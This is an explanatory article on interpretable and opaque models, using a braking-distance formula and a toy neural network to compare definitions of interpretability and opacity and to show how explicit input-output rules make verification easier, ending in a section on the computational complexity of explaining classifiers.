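# Interpretable and opaque models: what can be understood, what can be verified, and which uncertainty remains

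## Mathematical models, and the two ways of checking them

A mathematical model is a rule that turns numbers describing a situation (the inputs) into numbers somebody wants to know (the outputs). Most models also contain parameters, which are numbers inside the rule that stay fixed from one use to the next. Engineers use models to work out what load a bridge will bear, and hospitals use them to set drug doses. People usually act on the output before they can see whether it was right, so they have good reason to check the model first.

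Some models fit on one line, and a student can work through them by hand. Others, especially neural networks, have so many parameters that nobody can tell by reading them why a given input leads to a given output. For both kinds, checking the mathematics is separate from checking whether the model matches the world.

### A braking car

Suppose a car brakes hard on a level road. Friction pushes back on it with a force μmg, where m is the car's mass, g = 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of the grip between tyre and road. Dividing the force by the mass gives a constant deceleration of μg. A body that slows at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the stopping distance is

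d = v²/(2μg).

Here v and μ are the inputs, d is the output and g is a parameter. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and μ = 0.7, the formula gives 400/13.73, or about 29 m. *Stopping Distance for Auto*, a page of the online physics reference HyperPhysics, notes that the mass cancels out and that doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At 40 m/s the same car needs about 117 m.

Stopping distance depends heavily on the friction coefficient μ. According to HyperPhysics' *Auto stopping distance*, μ may reach 0.8 on a dry road under the best conditions. AASHTO (1994), the association of US state highway officials, bases its design distances on wet roads because wet pavement offers less grip. With μ at 0.4, the car that stopped in 29 m needs 51 m.

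The formula also leaves out some factors, including the slope of the road and the driver's reaction, which road-design notes from the University of Idaho count separately from the braking distance, d. The same notes add the slope, G, to the friction coefficient, which gives d = v²/(2g(μ + G)). On a 5% downhill gradient, G is −0.05 and the braking distance increases from 29 m to 31 m.

### Where the rule comes from

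To build a model, the modeller first picks a class of rules with some parameters left open, and then fits those parameters to observations. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) takes these two steps from the control theorist Lennart Ljung. A common way to fit the parameters is to choose the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between observed and computed outputs (Schoukens and Ljung, *Nonlinear System Identification*, 2019). Someone who has measured twenty stops on one road could find its μ this way.

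In a white-box model, theory supplies the class of rules. A standard example is Hooke's law, in which the force in a spring is proportional to its stretch. In a black-box model, the class is general enough to take almost any shape, and the data determine nearly everything about the rule chosen from it. A grey-box model combines theory and data. By that standard, the braking formula is slightly grey once someone measures μ on the road, since its form comes from Newton's laws and the value of μ comes from a test.

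The colours also have a second meaning, which causes confusion. Boos and colleagues describe how, as machine learning spread, engineers began to call a model white when people can follow its reasoning and black when they cannot. The two meanings often conflict. The finite element method, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves physical equations for all of them together, is based on theory, but its models can be too large for a reader to follow. A decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests, usually comes from data, yet a reader can follow a small one from top to bottom. It is clearer to keep the colours for a model's origin and to use *interpretable* and *opaque* for whether a competent person can follow it, though opacity has more than one cause.

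A model's origin still matters, especially for inputs unlike any in the data. A few measurements determine a linear model everywhere because it is a flat surface, but a nonlinear model can have any shape, so we can't infer the rest of it from measurements in one region. Schoukens and Ljung therefore tell users to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless they know the shape from physical insight.

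### What a neural network is

A neural network is a black-box model made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets them. A computer starts with random values for the parameters. It then measures the error on recorded examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these two steps many thousands of times.

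A toy version shows the mechanism. Take a network whose only input is speed, with three ReLU units and with weights that a person has picked by hand to imitate the braking formula at μ = 0.7:

f(v) = 0.73·max(0, v) + 1.46·max(0, v − 10) + 1.46·max(0, v − 20).

Below 10 m/s only the first unit contributes. The second switches on at 10 m/s and the third at 20 m/s. Each makes the line steeper, so the graph is a series of connected straight segments that follow the formula's curve.

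| Speed (m/s) | Formula (m) | Three-unit network (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| 30 | 65.5 | 65.7 |
| 50 | 182.0 | 138.7 |

Up to 30 m/s, the network and the formula agree to within about 2 m. Above that speed the network has no more bends, so its output continues in a straight line while the formula keeps curving upwards, and at 50 m/s they differ by 43 m. Someone with test data only up to 30 m/s would not detect this divergence.

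A realistic network to compare with the formula would take both v and μ as inputs, output a distance, and have hundreds or thousands of weights trained on recorded stops. What it could learn would depend on what people recorded about each stop. For example, R Documentation's *Speed and Stopping Distances of Cars*, a small dataset included with the statistics language R, lists the speed and distance of 50 stops from the 1920s. It has no column for friction, so a network trained on it could not learn how a wet road affects stopping distance.

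### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is an exact statement of what a model's outputs must satisfy for a stated set of inputs. A specification for the braking car might require that, for every speed from 0 to 50 m/s and every μ from 0.3 to 0.8, the distance is never negative and never falls when the speed rises. Verification means showing that the model meets its specification. This involves only the model, so it doesn't require a car. A proof covers every input in the stated set, not just those on which the model has been run.

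Validation means showing that a model, or its specification, fits the part of the world people use it for. This does need a car, a road and a tape measure.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes the two checks in nearly the same way. It defines verification as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. The standard also defines a domain for each check, which is the region of inputs over which the check has succeeded. The two domains can differ. For example, a program can compute v²/(2μg) correctly to ten digits at 90 m/s even if nobody has compared the result with a real stop at that speed.

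The intended use matters because a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, as Sargent (1996) stresses in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*. The modeller should set the required accuracy before building the model or very early in the process. An error of 3 m is harmless in a driving lesson but serious in an automatic brake that has to stop a car 1 m short of a pedestrian. Sargent defines verification more narrowly than NASA does, as checking only whether the computer program correctly carries out the model its designers had in mind.

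Validation is usually the harder of the two checks. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that verification can reach high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliably predicting physical events.

Specifications need validating too, as an accident at Warsaw in 1993 shows. On the Airbus A320, the spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) and reverse thrust became available only once the landing gear on both sides was bearing weight. This is a sensible rule, since either would be dangerous in the air. The aircraft landed on its right gear first, in heavy rain, and the left gear touched down about 9 seconds later, 1,525 m along the runway. The spoilers and reversers activated only then, and the wheel brakes, which also required the wheels to be spinning fast enough, followed about 4 seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the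 runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two people. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists other causes as well: the crew landed fast with a strong tailwind, and the commission calculated that the runway was too short for a landing in those conditions. The rule for detecting a landing worked as written, but its definition of "landed" did not cover an aircraft rolling along a flooded runway on one side's wheels.

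### Another meaning of "verification"

Some authors use "verification" in a much stronger sense, to mean proof that a model is true of the world. The best-known statement of this view is *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). The paper starts from the Latin *verus*, "true", and argues that a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, one that no omitted influence can affect. A groundwater model is never closed in this sense, because it needs measurements of rock and soil that are always incomplete.

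The disagreement is partly about terminology. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the purely mathematical components of a model may be verifiable, just as an algorithm in a computer program may be, and engineers use "verification" to mean checking these components. Oreskes and colleagues object to hydrologists calling a model "verified" after tuning it on half of their data and comparing it with the other half. An engineer would call that comparison validation, but they doubt that it is even that, since modellers usually find a mismatch with the second half and keep tuning the model. Their further claim that nobody can validate a model of a natural system at all is about nature as well as terminology.

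In ecology, too, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors described validation as essential and others as impossible. Anyone who reads the phrase "a verified model" therefore has to find out which statement someone checked, and whether they checked it against the real world.

### Three questions for the formula and the network

Three questions apply equally to the braking formula and to its neural rival:

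- Can anyone say why it gives this output for this input?
- Can anyone prove a property of all its outputs?
- Does it fit the road?

Whether people can understand a model is a separate question from whether they can trust it, because in practice a model they understand is not always trustworthy.

In aircraft braking, the mathematics is clear but the models can fit poorly. *Slippery When Wet* (O'Callaghan, 2016) examines six jets that ran off the end of wet runways. O'Callaghan, an aircraft performance specialist at the US National Transportation Safety Board, used Newton's laws to calculate the friction each aircraft's wheels had achieved from its recorded motion. It was significantly lower than industry-accepted models predicted, and lower than the flight manuals assumed. The error was in the value used for friction, which was too high, and not in the algebra. Because d is proportional to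 1/μ in the braking formula, a μ that is twice the true value halves the computed distance.

It is also possible to prove something about a model without being able to explain its outputs. If the last operation in the stopping-distance network is a ReLU, the output is max(0, s) for some number s, so it can never be negative, whatever the speed, the friction or the weights. This proof does not explain why the network gives 31 m for a particular stop when the formula gives 29 m. Nor is it evidence that the network fits the data, since a network that returned zero for every input would also never give a negative output.

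A model can fit well without a proof about its outputs or a settled explanation of its success. In *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 30 minutes of driving data to predict the sideways force on a Toyota Supra's front tyres. The network was tiny, with layers of 8 and 16 units, and used a smooth S-shaped function called tanh instead of the ReLU. The team replaced the standard physics-based tyre model in the car's controller with this network and had the car drift around a circle of 15 m radius while braking. Once the drift was steady, the average error in speed was 41% lower with the network, and the average distance from the intended path was 55% lower. The paper contains no proof about the network's outputs and only a tentative explanation for the improvement. The physics-based model may have become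 less accurate as the tyres heated up and lost grip, while the network's training data may have covered a wide range of tyre temperatures.

However, the network's average speed error was 49% higher than the physics-based model's while the car was still entering the drift. Less than 5% of the training data came from that phase, which Broadbent and colleagues think may explain the difference. They also suspect delays in the force estimates used for training.

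## What makes a model interpretable or opaque

If an interpretable model is one that a competent person can follow, the definition must also specify what that person has to follow. It could be the arithmetic for one input, the meaning of the parameters, or the procedure that set them. Computer scientists and philosophers have drawn these distinctions differently, and a model can count as interpretable under one definition and opaque under another.

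### Lipton: the calculation, the parts and the training

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes machine-learning papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term. It distinguishes three properties: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. The braking formula and the three-unit network that imitates it are both easily simulatable. The time limit is a matter of judgement, but people calculate so slowly that any reasonable limit rules out models that require very many calculations.

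A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the braking formula, μ is grip and g is gravity. The three-unit network is less clear, because a person can say what each weight does to the graph, but no weight corresponds to anything about tyres or roads. Even a tiny model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous columns of numbers.

Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Lipton found no such understanding of the methods that train deep (many-layered) networks. Ten years later, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) still describes a gap in understanding. It distinguishes prediction opacity, not knowing what real-world patterns a trained network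 encodes, from learning opacity, not understanding how training produced that network. Even designers with full access to the training process struggle to explain some of its effects, such as "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its examples. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to the influence of the starting weights and training data, and to feedback from each update to the next. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so they think some of the opacity may be irreducible.

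Some later papers use Lipton's terms differently. An influential survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. If the weights of the three-unit network had come from training, a student could run the network on paper and still be unable to show that a second training run would reach the same weights. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights would meet that standard, even if nobody understood its training.

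### Humphreys: what a person can know about a process

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

The reference to time matters because people learn. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity depends on what someone knows at the moment, so study can reduce it. Essential opacity depends on the person's capacities, and study cannot remove it. Humphreys considers computer simulations essentially opaque to all of us, since no human can examine and justify every step of the computation.

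It is less clear which elements are relevant. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) shows that this is a problem for the definition whether the elements are large or small. Large elements, such as "solve the equations for this hour", matter, but there are few enough for a scientist to know them all. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed changing the definition so that a computation is opaque if people cannot check all of its steps by hand.

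Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every calculation in a simulation. She knows that some variable exceeded 1 at a certain step, but she may not know which earlier values were responsible, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Susan can therefore verify the computation without understanding it. Beisbart defines opacity as how difficult average scientists find it to know and understand why an outcome arose. On this account, understanding includes being able to work out how the outcome would change if the inputs or assumptions changed slightly.

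### Creel: the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency at different levels of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

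A system can have one of these without the others. Cosmologists in the Dark Energy Survey knew exactly which function they wanted to compute, but when they compared the results of two standard software packages, they found coding errors that their field had not noticed. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would find nothing wrong. Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers have added patches that make the program work but have no basis in theory.

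Creel also criticises both earlier accounts. Humphreys describes simulations as too fast for people to follow. Creel objects that even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to follow, and that a person can read the log afterwards, so the real obstacle is length. Against Lipton, Creel argues that stepping through the calculation for one input reveals little about the whole model, since one path may be easy to follow while the rest are hard to follow. Creel acknowledges that Lipton's wording might already require a person to manage every path.

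### Secrecy, size and missing concepts

People also call a model opaque when they aren't allowed to see it. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, a lack of technical skill in the audience, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Publishing the model removes the first and teaching removes the second, but neither is enough for the third, which affects even experts with full access.

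Scale explains only part of that opacity. Adding up a million receipts by hand would be tedious, but anyone can understand the total. A harder problem is that people have no concepts for what the parts do. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Physicists already have those concepts from elsewhere, but people may have to invent the ones they need for a neural network. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later called this problem in deep networks representational opacity, meaning that no one can tell how the network represents its subject.

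An experiment on image-recognition networks suggests that size alone does not determine how opaque a network is. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from people to test how well they could tell where in an image a network's feature responds and what it represents. Across the six networks tested, general-purpose networks were consistently harder to interpret than networks of the same size trained on labelled images. Interpretability was uncorrelated with how well the networks performed their tasks. Because the experiment tested single features, it provides evidence about decomposability, not about whether anyone could simulate a whole network.

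### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four models that are hard to classify. It leaves out run transparency, which depends mostly on what records people kept.

| | Decision tree, 10,000 leaves | Linear model, 5,000 correlated inputs | Fluid simulation | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | One path yes, whole tree no | Barely | No | No |
| Decomposable | Yes, if the inputs have plain meanings | Disputable | Yes | No |
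| Algorithmically transparent | Depends on the training method | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| Free of essential opacity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Functionally transparent | Disputable | Yes | Yes, if free of patches | No |
| Structurally transparent | Yes | Yes | Depends on the code | In part |

A decision tree with 10,000 leaves contains 9,999 yes-or-no tests, but if it is balanced, a single input passes through only 13 or 14 of them. Lipton anticipates this case and suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed per input. Someone refused a loan could follow their own path in a minute, while a regulator who wants to know how the tree treats applicants in general would have to examine all 10,000 leaves. Whether the tree is functionally transparent depends on whether having a list of 10,000 rules counts as knowing the algorithm.

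Even the short path through a decision tree can mislead, because it may include irrelevant tests. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an example with two inputs, in which the path reads "x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so the output is 1". But the output is 1 whenever x₂ is 1, so the test on x₁ is irrelevant. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that for some functions a path can contain arbitrarily more irrelevant tests than relevant ones, and finds irrelevant tests throughout trees in practical use. It also provides fast algorithms that remove these tests from the explanation without changing the tree.

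**The linear model.** The output is a weighted sum, and at 30 seconds per multiplication a person could compute it in about 42 hours. The weights are harder to interpret than the sum. Take two inputs and an output, all rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let r be the correlation between the inputs, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the output. Least squares gives the second input the weight

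w₂ = (c₂ − r·c₁)/(1 − r²).

With c₁ = 0.6, c₂ = 0.5 and r = 0.95, w₂ is −0.72. If the modeller drops the first input, w₂ changes sign and becomes c₂, or +0.5, even though the data on the second input are unchanged. The small denominator also makes the weights large. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) predicts this pattern whenever two inputs are highly correlated. With 5,000 correlated inputs, sign changes and large weights can occur throughout the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

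A stable weight can also mislead, because a model can give weight to a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so the model gives age a weight to correct for it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple algebraic example. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s exactly. The weight on x₂ is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains only the disturbance d.

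The linear model is easy to interpret if the question is what it will do, because raising one input by 1 while the rest stay fixed changes the output by that input's weight. But the weight on age is a poor guide to how age relates to the disease.

Suppose a fluid simulation divides a volume of water into a million cells and updates each one 10,000 times. A person doing one update per second would need more than 300 years. The run is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, yet every number in it has a plain meaning, such as the pressure at a certain place and time. The programmers know the equations and the method of solving them, so the program has functional transparency. Lipton's algorithmic transparency does not apply because nobody trained the program.

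Under Beisbart's definition, a model can be opaque even to users who know its assumptions. The British climate model HadCM3 gave a sea level rise of 0.44 m from 1990 to 2100, and its users find it extremely difficult to work out how that figure would change if clouds were treated differently. Climate scientists do change the program and run it again, but Beisbart replies that each run takes a lot of computer time, and that experience with many runs mostly teaches people the direction of an effect and not its size. This reply is weaker for small simulations that finish in seconds. Beisbart also leaves open whether the knower is a person alone or a person with a computer, and the minimum level of essential opacity could be much lower for a person with a computer.

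An open-weight language model is a neural network that produces text and whose developer has published all its trained parameters, or weights. In a typical design with 8 billion weights, producing each word or piece of a word takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, which would take about 250 years at one per second. A single weight rarely means anything on its own, and nobody can derive the trained weights from a theory of training. As in Creel's account of neural networks, someone with the weights can trace the response of every unit but still doesn't know why the network gave its answer or how much each unit contributed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data.

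Most open-weight models come without their training data, training pipelines or settings, according to *Instella* (2025), which presents a language model with its data recipes and training code. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that even if these were published, an auditor who can't reproduce the training couldn't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. The paper concludes that openness doesn't bring language models the benefits it brings ordinary software.

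### The model, the person and the question

In several of these cases, whether a model counts as interpretable depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Some authors nevertheless consider interpretability or opacity a property of the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as mainly a feature of the model's form. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any limitation of the people who use them. By contrast, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that an algorithm can be opaque to only some of its users.

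Interpretability depends on both the model and the person trying to understand it. A decision tree with 9,999 tests is the same size for everybody, but some people can understand more of it than others. Once the person is fixed, interpretability looks like a property of the model alone. Beisbart fixes the person by referring to average scientists who have just built the system and used it for the first time.

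Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on the question being asked about it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with and on what they want to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour can accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants to guarantee the model's performance.

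Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn the dependence on a person into a formal definition. Let m be the model, h the person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

The left side is the model's output, translated for the person. The right side is the answer the person works out from the translated input. If the two always agree, the person can predict the model's output. In principle, any function is interpretable under this definition, given a suitable translation and a capable enough reasoner. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) therefore adds requirements for people with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model and the person must mean the same thing by each concept,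 the output must depend on those concepts alone, and the concepts must combine in ways the person can handle. Even a well-defined rule can fail the last requirement, for example by joining a thousand conditions.

If the two sides agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. A driver who knows only the braking formula can use it to predict the three-unit network's output well up to 30 m/s, but increasingly badly above that. Someone who reads the network's three terms can predict its output at every speed. The same network is therefore partly interpretable to the driver and completely interpretable to someone who reads its terms.

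Researchers can measure how interpretable a model is by asking people questions about it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by giving people multiple-choice questions about the outputs of formulas and counting the correct answers. It measured decomposability by asking how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. Such scores depend on the people tested as well as the formula, so another group could score differently.

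A claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies who must be able to understand the model, what question they must be able to answer about it, for which range of inputs, and how often they must succeed. The claim can also become true without any change to the model, when people learn more or find better concepts for describing its parts.

Testing people on examples cannot show that they can predict a model's output for every input. An image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Someone who has correctly predicted the output for a million of them has covered almost none. To be sure about the others, they need a reason that applies to images they haven't seen. The braking formula provides such a reason for stopping distances, because the same short expression gives the distance at every speed.

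## Why explicit input-output relations make a model easier to verify

A fact about the form of an explicit rule holds for every input. For example, someone who knows from the form where in a range the output is largest can verify that the output stays below a limit throughout that range by checking only that point. How much checking this saves depends on the form of the rule and the property being verified.

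### One corner of the range

Take the braking formula, d = v²/(2μg), for speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose the specification requires the distance to stay below 155 m. The range contains infinitely many pairs of v and μ, so nobody can try them all. But v appears only as a square in the numerator, so more speed always means a longer distance, and μ appears only in the denominator, so more grip always means a shorter one. From any pair in the range, raise the speed to 30 m/s and then lower μ to 0.3. Neither step can shorten the distance, and every pair ends at the same corner, where

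d = 900/(2 · 0.3 · 9.81) ≈ 153 m.

This one calculation proves the specification for the whole range. The opposite corner, 10 m/s and a grip of 0.8, gives the minimum of about 6.4 m. Adding the road's slope, with G from −0.05 to 0.05, makes the check no harder, because the distance falls as G rises. The worst corner therefore has G = −0.05 and a distance of about 183 m. These are all facts about the formula and don't establish whether a real road might offer less grip than 0.3.

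The worst case of an explicit formula is not always at a corner. Imagine a lane of cars, each 5 m long, whose drivers leave a gap of one second's travel plus the full braking distance. The number of cars passing a given point per second is

q = v/(5 + v + v²/(2μg)).

With μ at 0.7, q rises from 0.42 at 5 m/s to a maximum of 0.45 at about 8.3 m/s, then falls to 0.30 at 30 m/s. Checking only the two ends would therefore miss the maximum. That check is enough only if the output has been shown to move in one direction across the whole range. Here, the maximum can be found from the formula by setting its derivative to zero, which gives v = √(10μg).

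### Linear models and decision trees

A linear model has the form y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Let each input xᵢ range from lᵢ to uᵢ, so that the inputs together fill a box. The terms don't affect one another, so the largest output comes from choosing the upper end for every positive weight and the lower end for every negative one:

max y = b + Σ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

Replacing both occurrences of max with min gives the smallest output. A box with 5,000 inputs has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ corners, and the rule with max finds the largest output among them with 10,000 multiplications.

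A modeller can use the rule without interpreting the weights. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the weights were 1.28 and −0.72. If both inputs range from −2 to 2, the output is at most 4.0, whatever the negative weight means. This bound is correct but loose, because the output reaches it only at (2, −2). The data would almost never contain that point, since the difference between the inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.32. If the modeller knows that the inputs never differ by more than 1, adding that condition lowers the maximum to 1.85. Finding the maximum then means solving a linear program, which computers can also do quickly.

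A decision tree divides its inputs into boxes. Each test on the way to a leaf cuts off part of the range of one input, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, as *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) describes. The leaves together cover every input, so checking every leaf checks the whole tree. Here is a tree with four leaves that estimates stopping distances cautiously over the same range as before, 10 to 30 m/s and 0.3 to 0.8:

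| Leaf | Tree's output (m) | Formula at the leaf's worst corner (m) |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 20, μ > 0.5 | 45 | 40.8 |
| v ≤ 20, μ ≤ 0.5 | 70 | 68.0 |
| v > 20, μ > 0.5 | 95 | 91.7 |
| v > 20, μ ≤ 0.5 | 155 | 152.9 |

Four comparisons prove that the tree never gives a shorter distance than the formula, but they don't show that the tree is accurate. At 21 m/s and μ = 0.8, the tree gives 95 m and the formula gives 28 m.

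The boxes also show how far an input can move before the output changes. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) gives an algorithm that finds this distance for a single tree in time proportional to the tree's size. The algorithm measures the distance from the input to each leaf with a different output and takes the smallest. For the tree with 10,000 leaves, this means at most 10,000 short calculations.

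### A function known only by its outputs

Someone who can run a model but can't see its rule has to choose inputs and hope that they are representative. With five inputs and 100 values of each, a full grid takes 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ runs, or nearly four months at a thousand runs per second. Even then the grid proves nothing about the points in between. The function

v²/(2μg) + 1000 · sin²(πv)

agrees with the braking formula at every whole-number speed and exceeds it by a kilometre halfway between. No test at whole-number speeds could distinguish the two.

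A bound on the slope would limit how much the output can vary between runs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of a single input, and the runs are h apart. Every input then lies within h/2 of a run, so the true maximum exceeds the largest observed output by at most Lh/2. At μ = 0.7 and speeds up to 30 m/s, the slope of the braking formula never exceeds 4.4 m per m/s. The largest output at whole-number speeds is 65.5 m, so the maximum over all speeds is at most 67.7 m. With five inputs, however, halving the spacing in each multiplies the number of runs by 2⁵ = 32.

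The runs alone can't establish the bound L, because the function with the sine term would pass the same tests. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) studies how many runs an algorithm needs to find a maximum and certify its accuracy. It assumes that the user already knows a valid L, and notes that in practice the smallest valid L is rarely known exactly for black-box problems. For the braking formula, L came from the derivative. For the three-unit network that imitates the formula, L comes from the weights, which limit the slope to at most 0.73 + 1.46 + 1.46 = 3.65. Visible weights therefore help with verification even when nobody can interpret them, and algorithms for verifying larger networks also use them.

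### Four questions about a classifier

The examples so far suggest that some kinds of model are easier to check than others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves theorems to this effect, comparing three kinds of model whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may rejoin, and no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A multilayer network has layers of ReLU units between the inputs and the output.

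For each kind they ask how hard it is to answer four questions, or queries, about a decision. Imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers:

- **Smallest change:** What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip the output? An author might learn that a better introduction and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are? The journal might reject every paper that is over ten pages long and in small type.
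- **Checking a sufficient reason:** Does a given set of inputs guarantee the output?
- **Counting completions:** If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give the output 1?

Checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem. The fixed values define a set of inputs, and the specification is that the model gives the same output for all of them.

Complexity theory sorts such problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the model. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a changed input that flips the output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all the others. Most computer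 scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

With coNP-complete problems, it is the "no" that has a short proof. One counterexample is enough to refute a property, but nobody knows a short way to prove in every case that there are no counterexamples. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, and researchers believe they are harder still. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Barceló and colleagues' results are:

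| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The easy entries depend on the same structure as the earlier checks. For example, a perceptron with weights 3, −5 and −2 might output 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the sum is 1. Flipping the first input would lower the sum by 3, flipping the second would lower it by 5, and flipping the third would raise it by 2. Flipping the second lowers the sum the most, to −4, so one flip is enough to change the output. In general, an algorithm ranks the inputs by how far each flip moves the sum towards the threshold, then flips them in that order until the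 output changes.

In a decision diagram, an algorithm can check whether a set of fixed values is a sufficient reason for an output by following every path that agrees with those values and looking for a different output. If the diagram is a tree, counting the inputs that produce a 1 is just as simple. A leaf below k tests accounts for 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so the algorithm adds up these numbers for the leaves labelled 1.

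### Why the network questions are hard

ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) is NOT, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is AND, because it equals 1 only when both inputs do. Combining these gates gives OR. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any logic circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time, so questions that are hard to answer for circuits are also hard to answer for networks.

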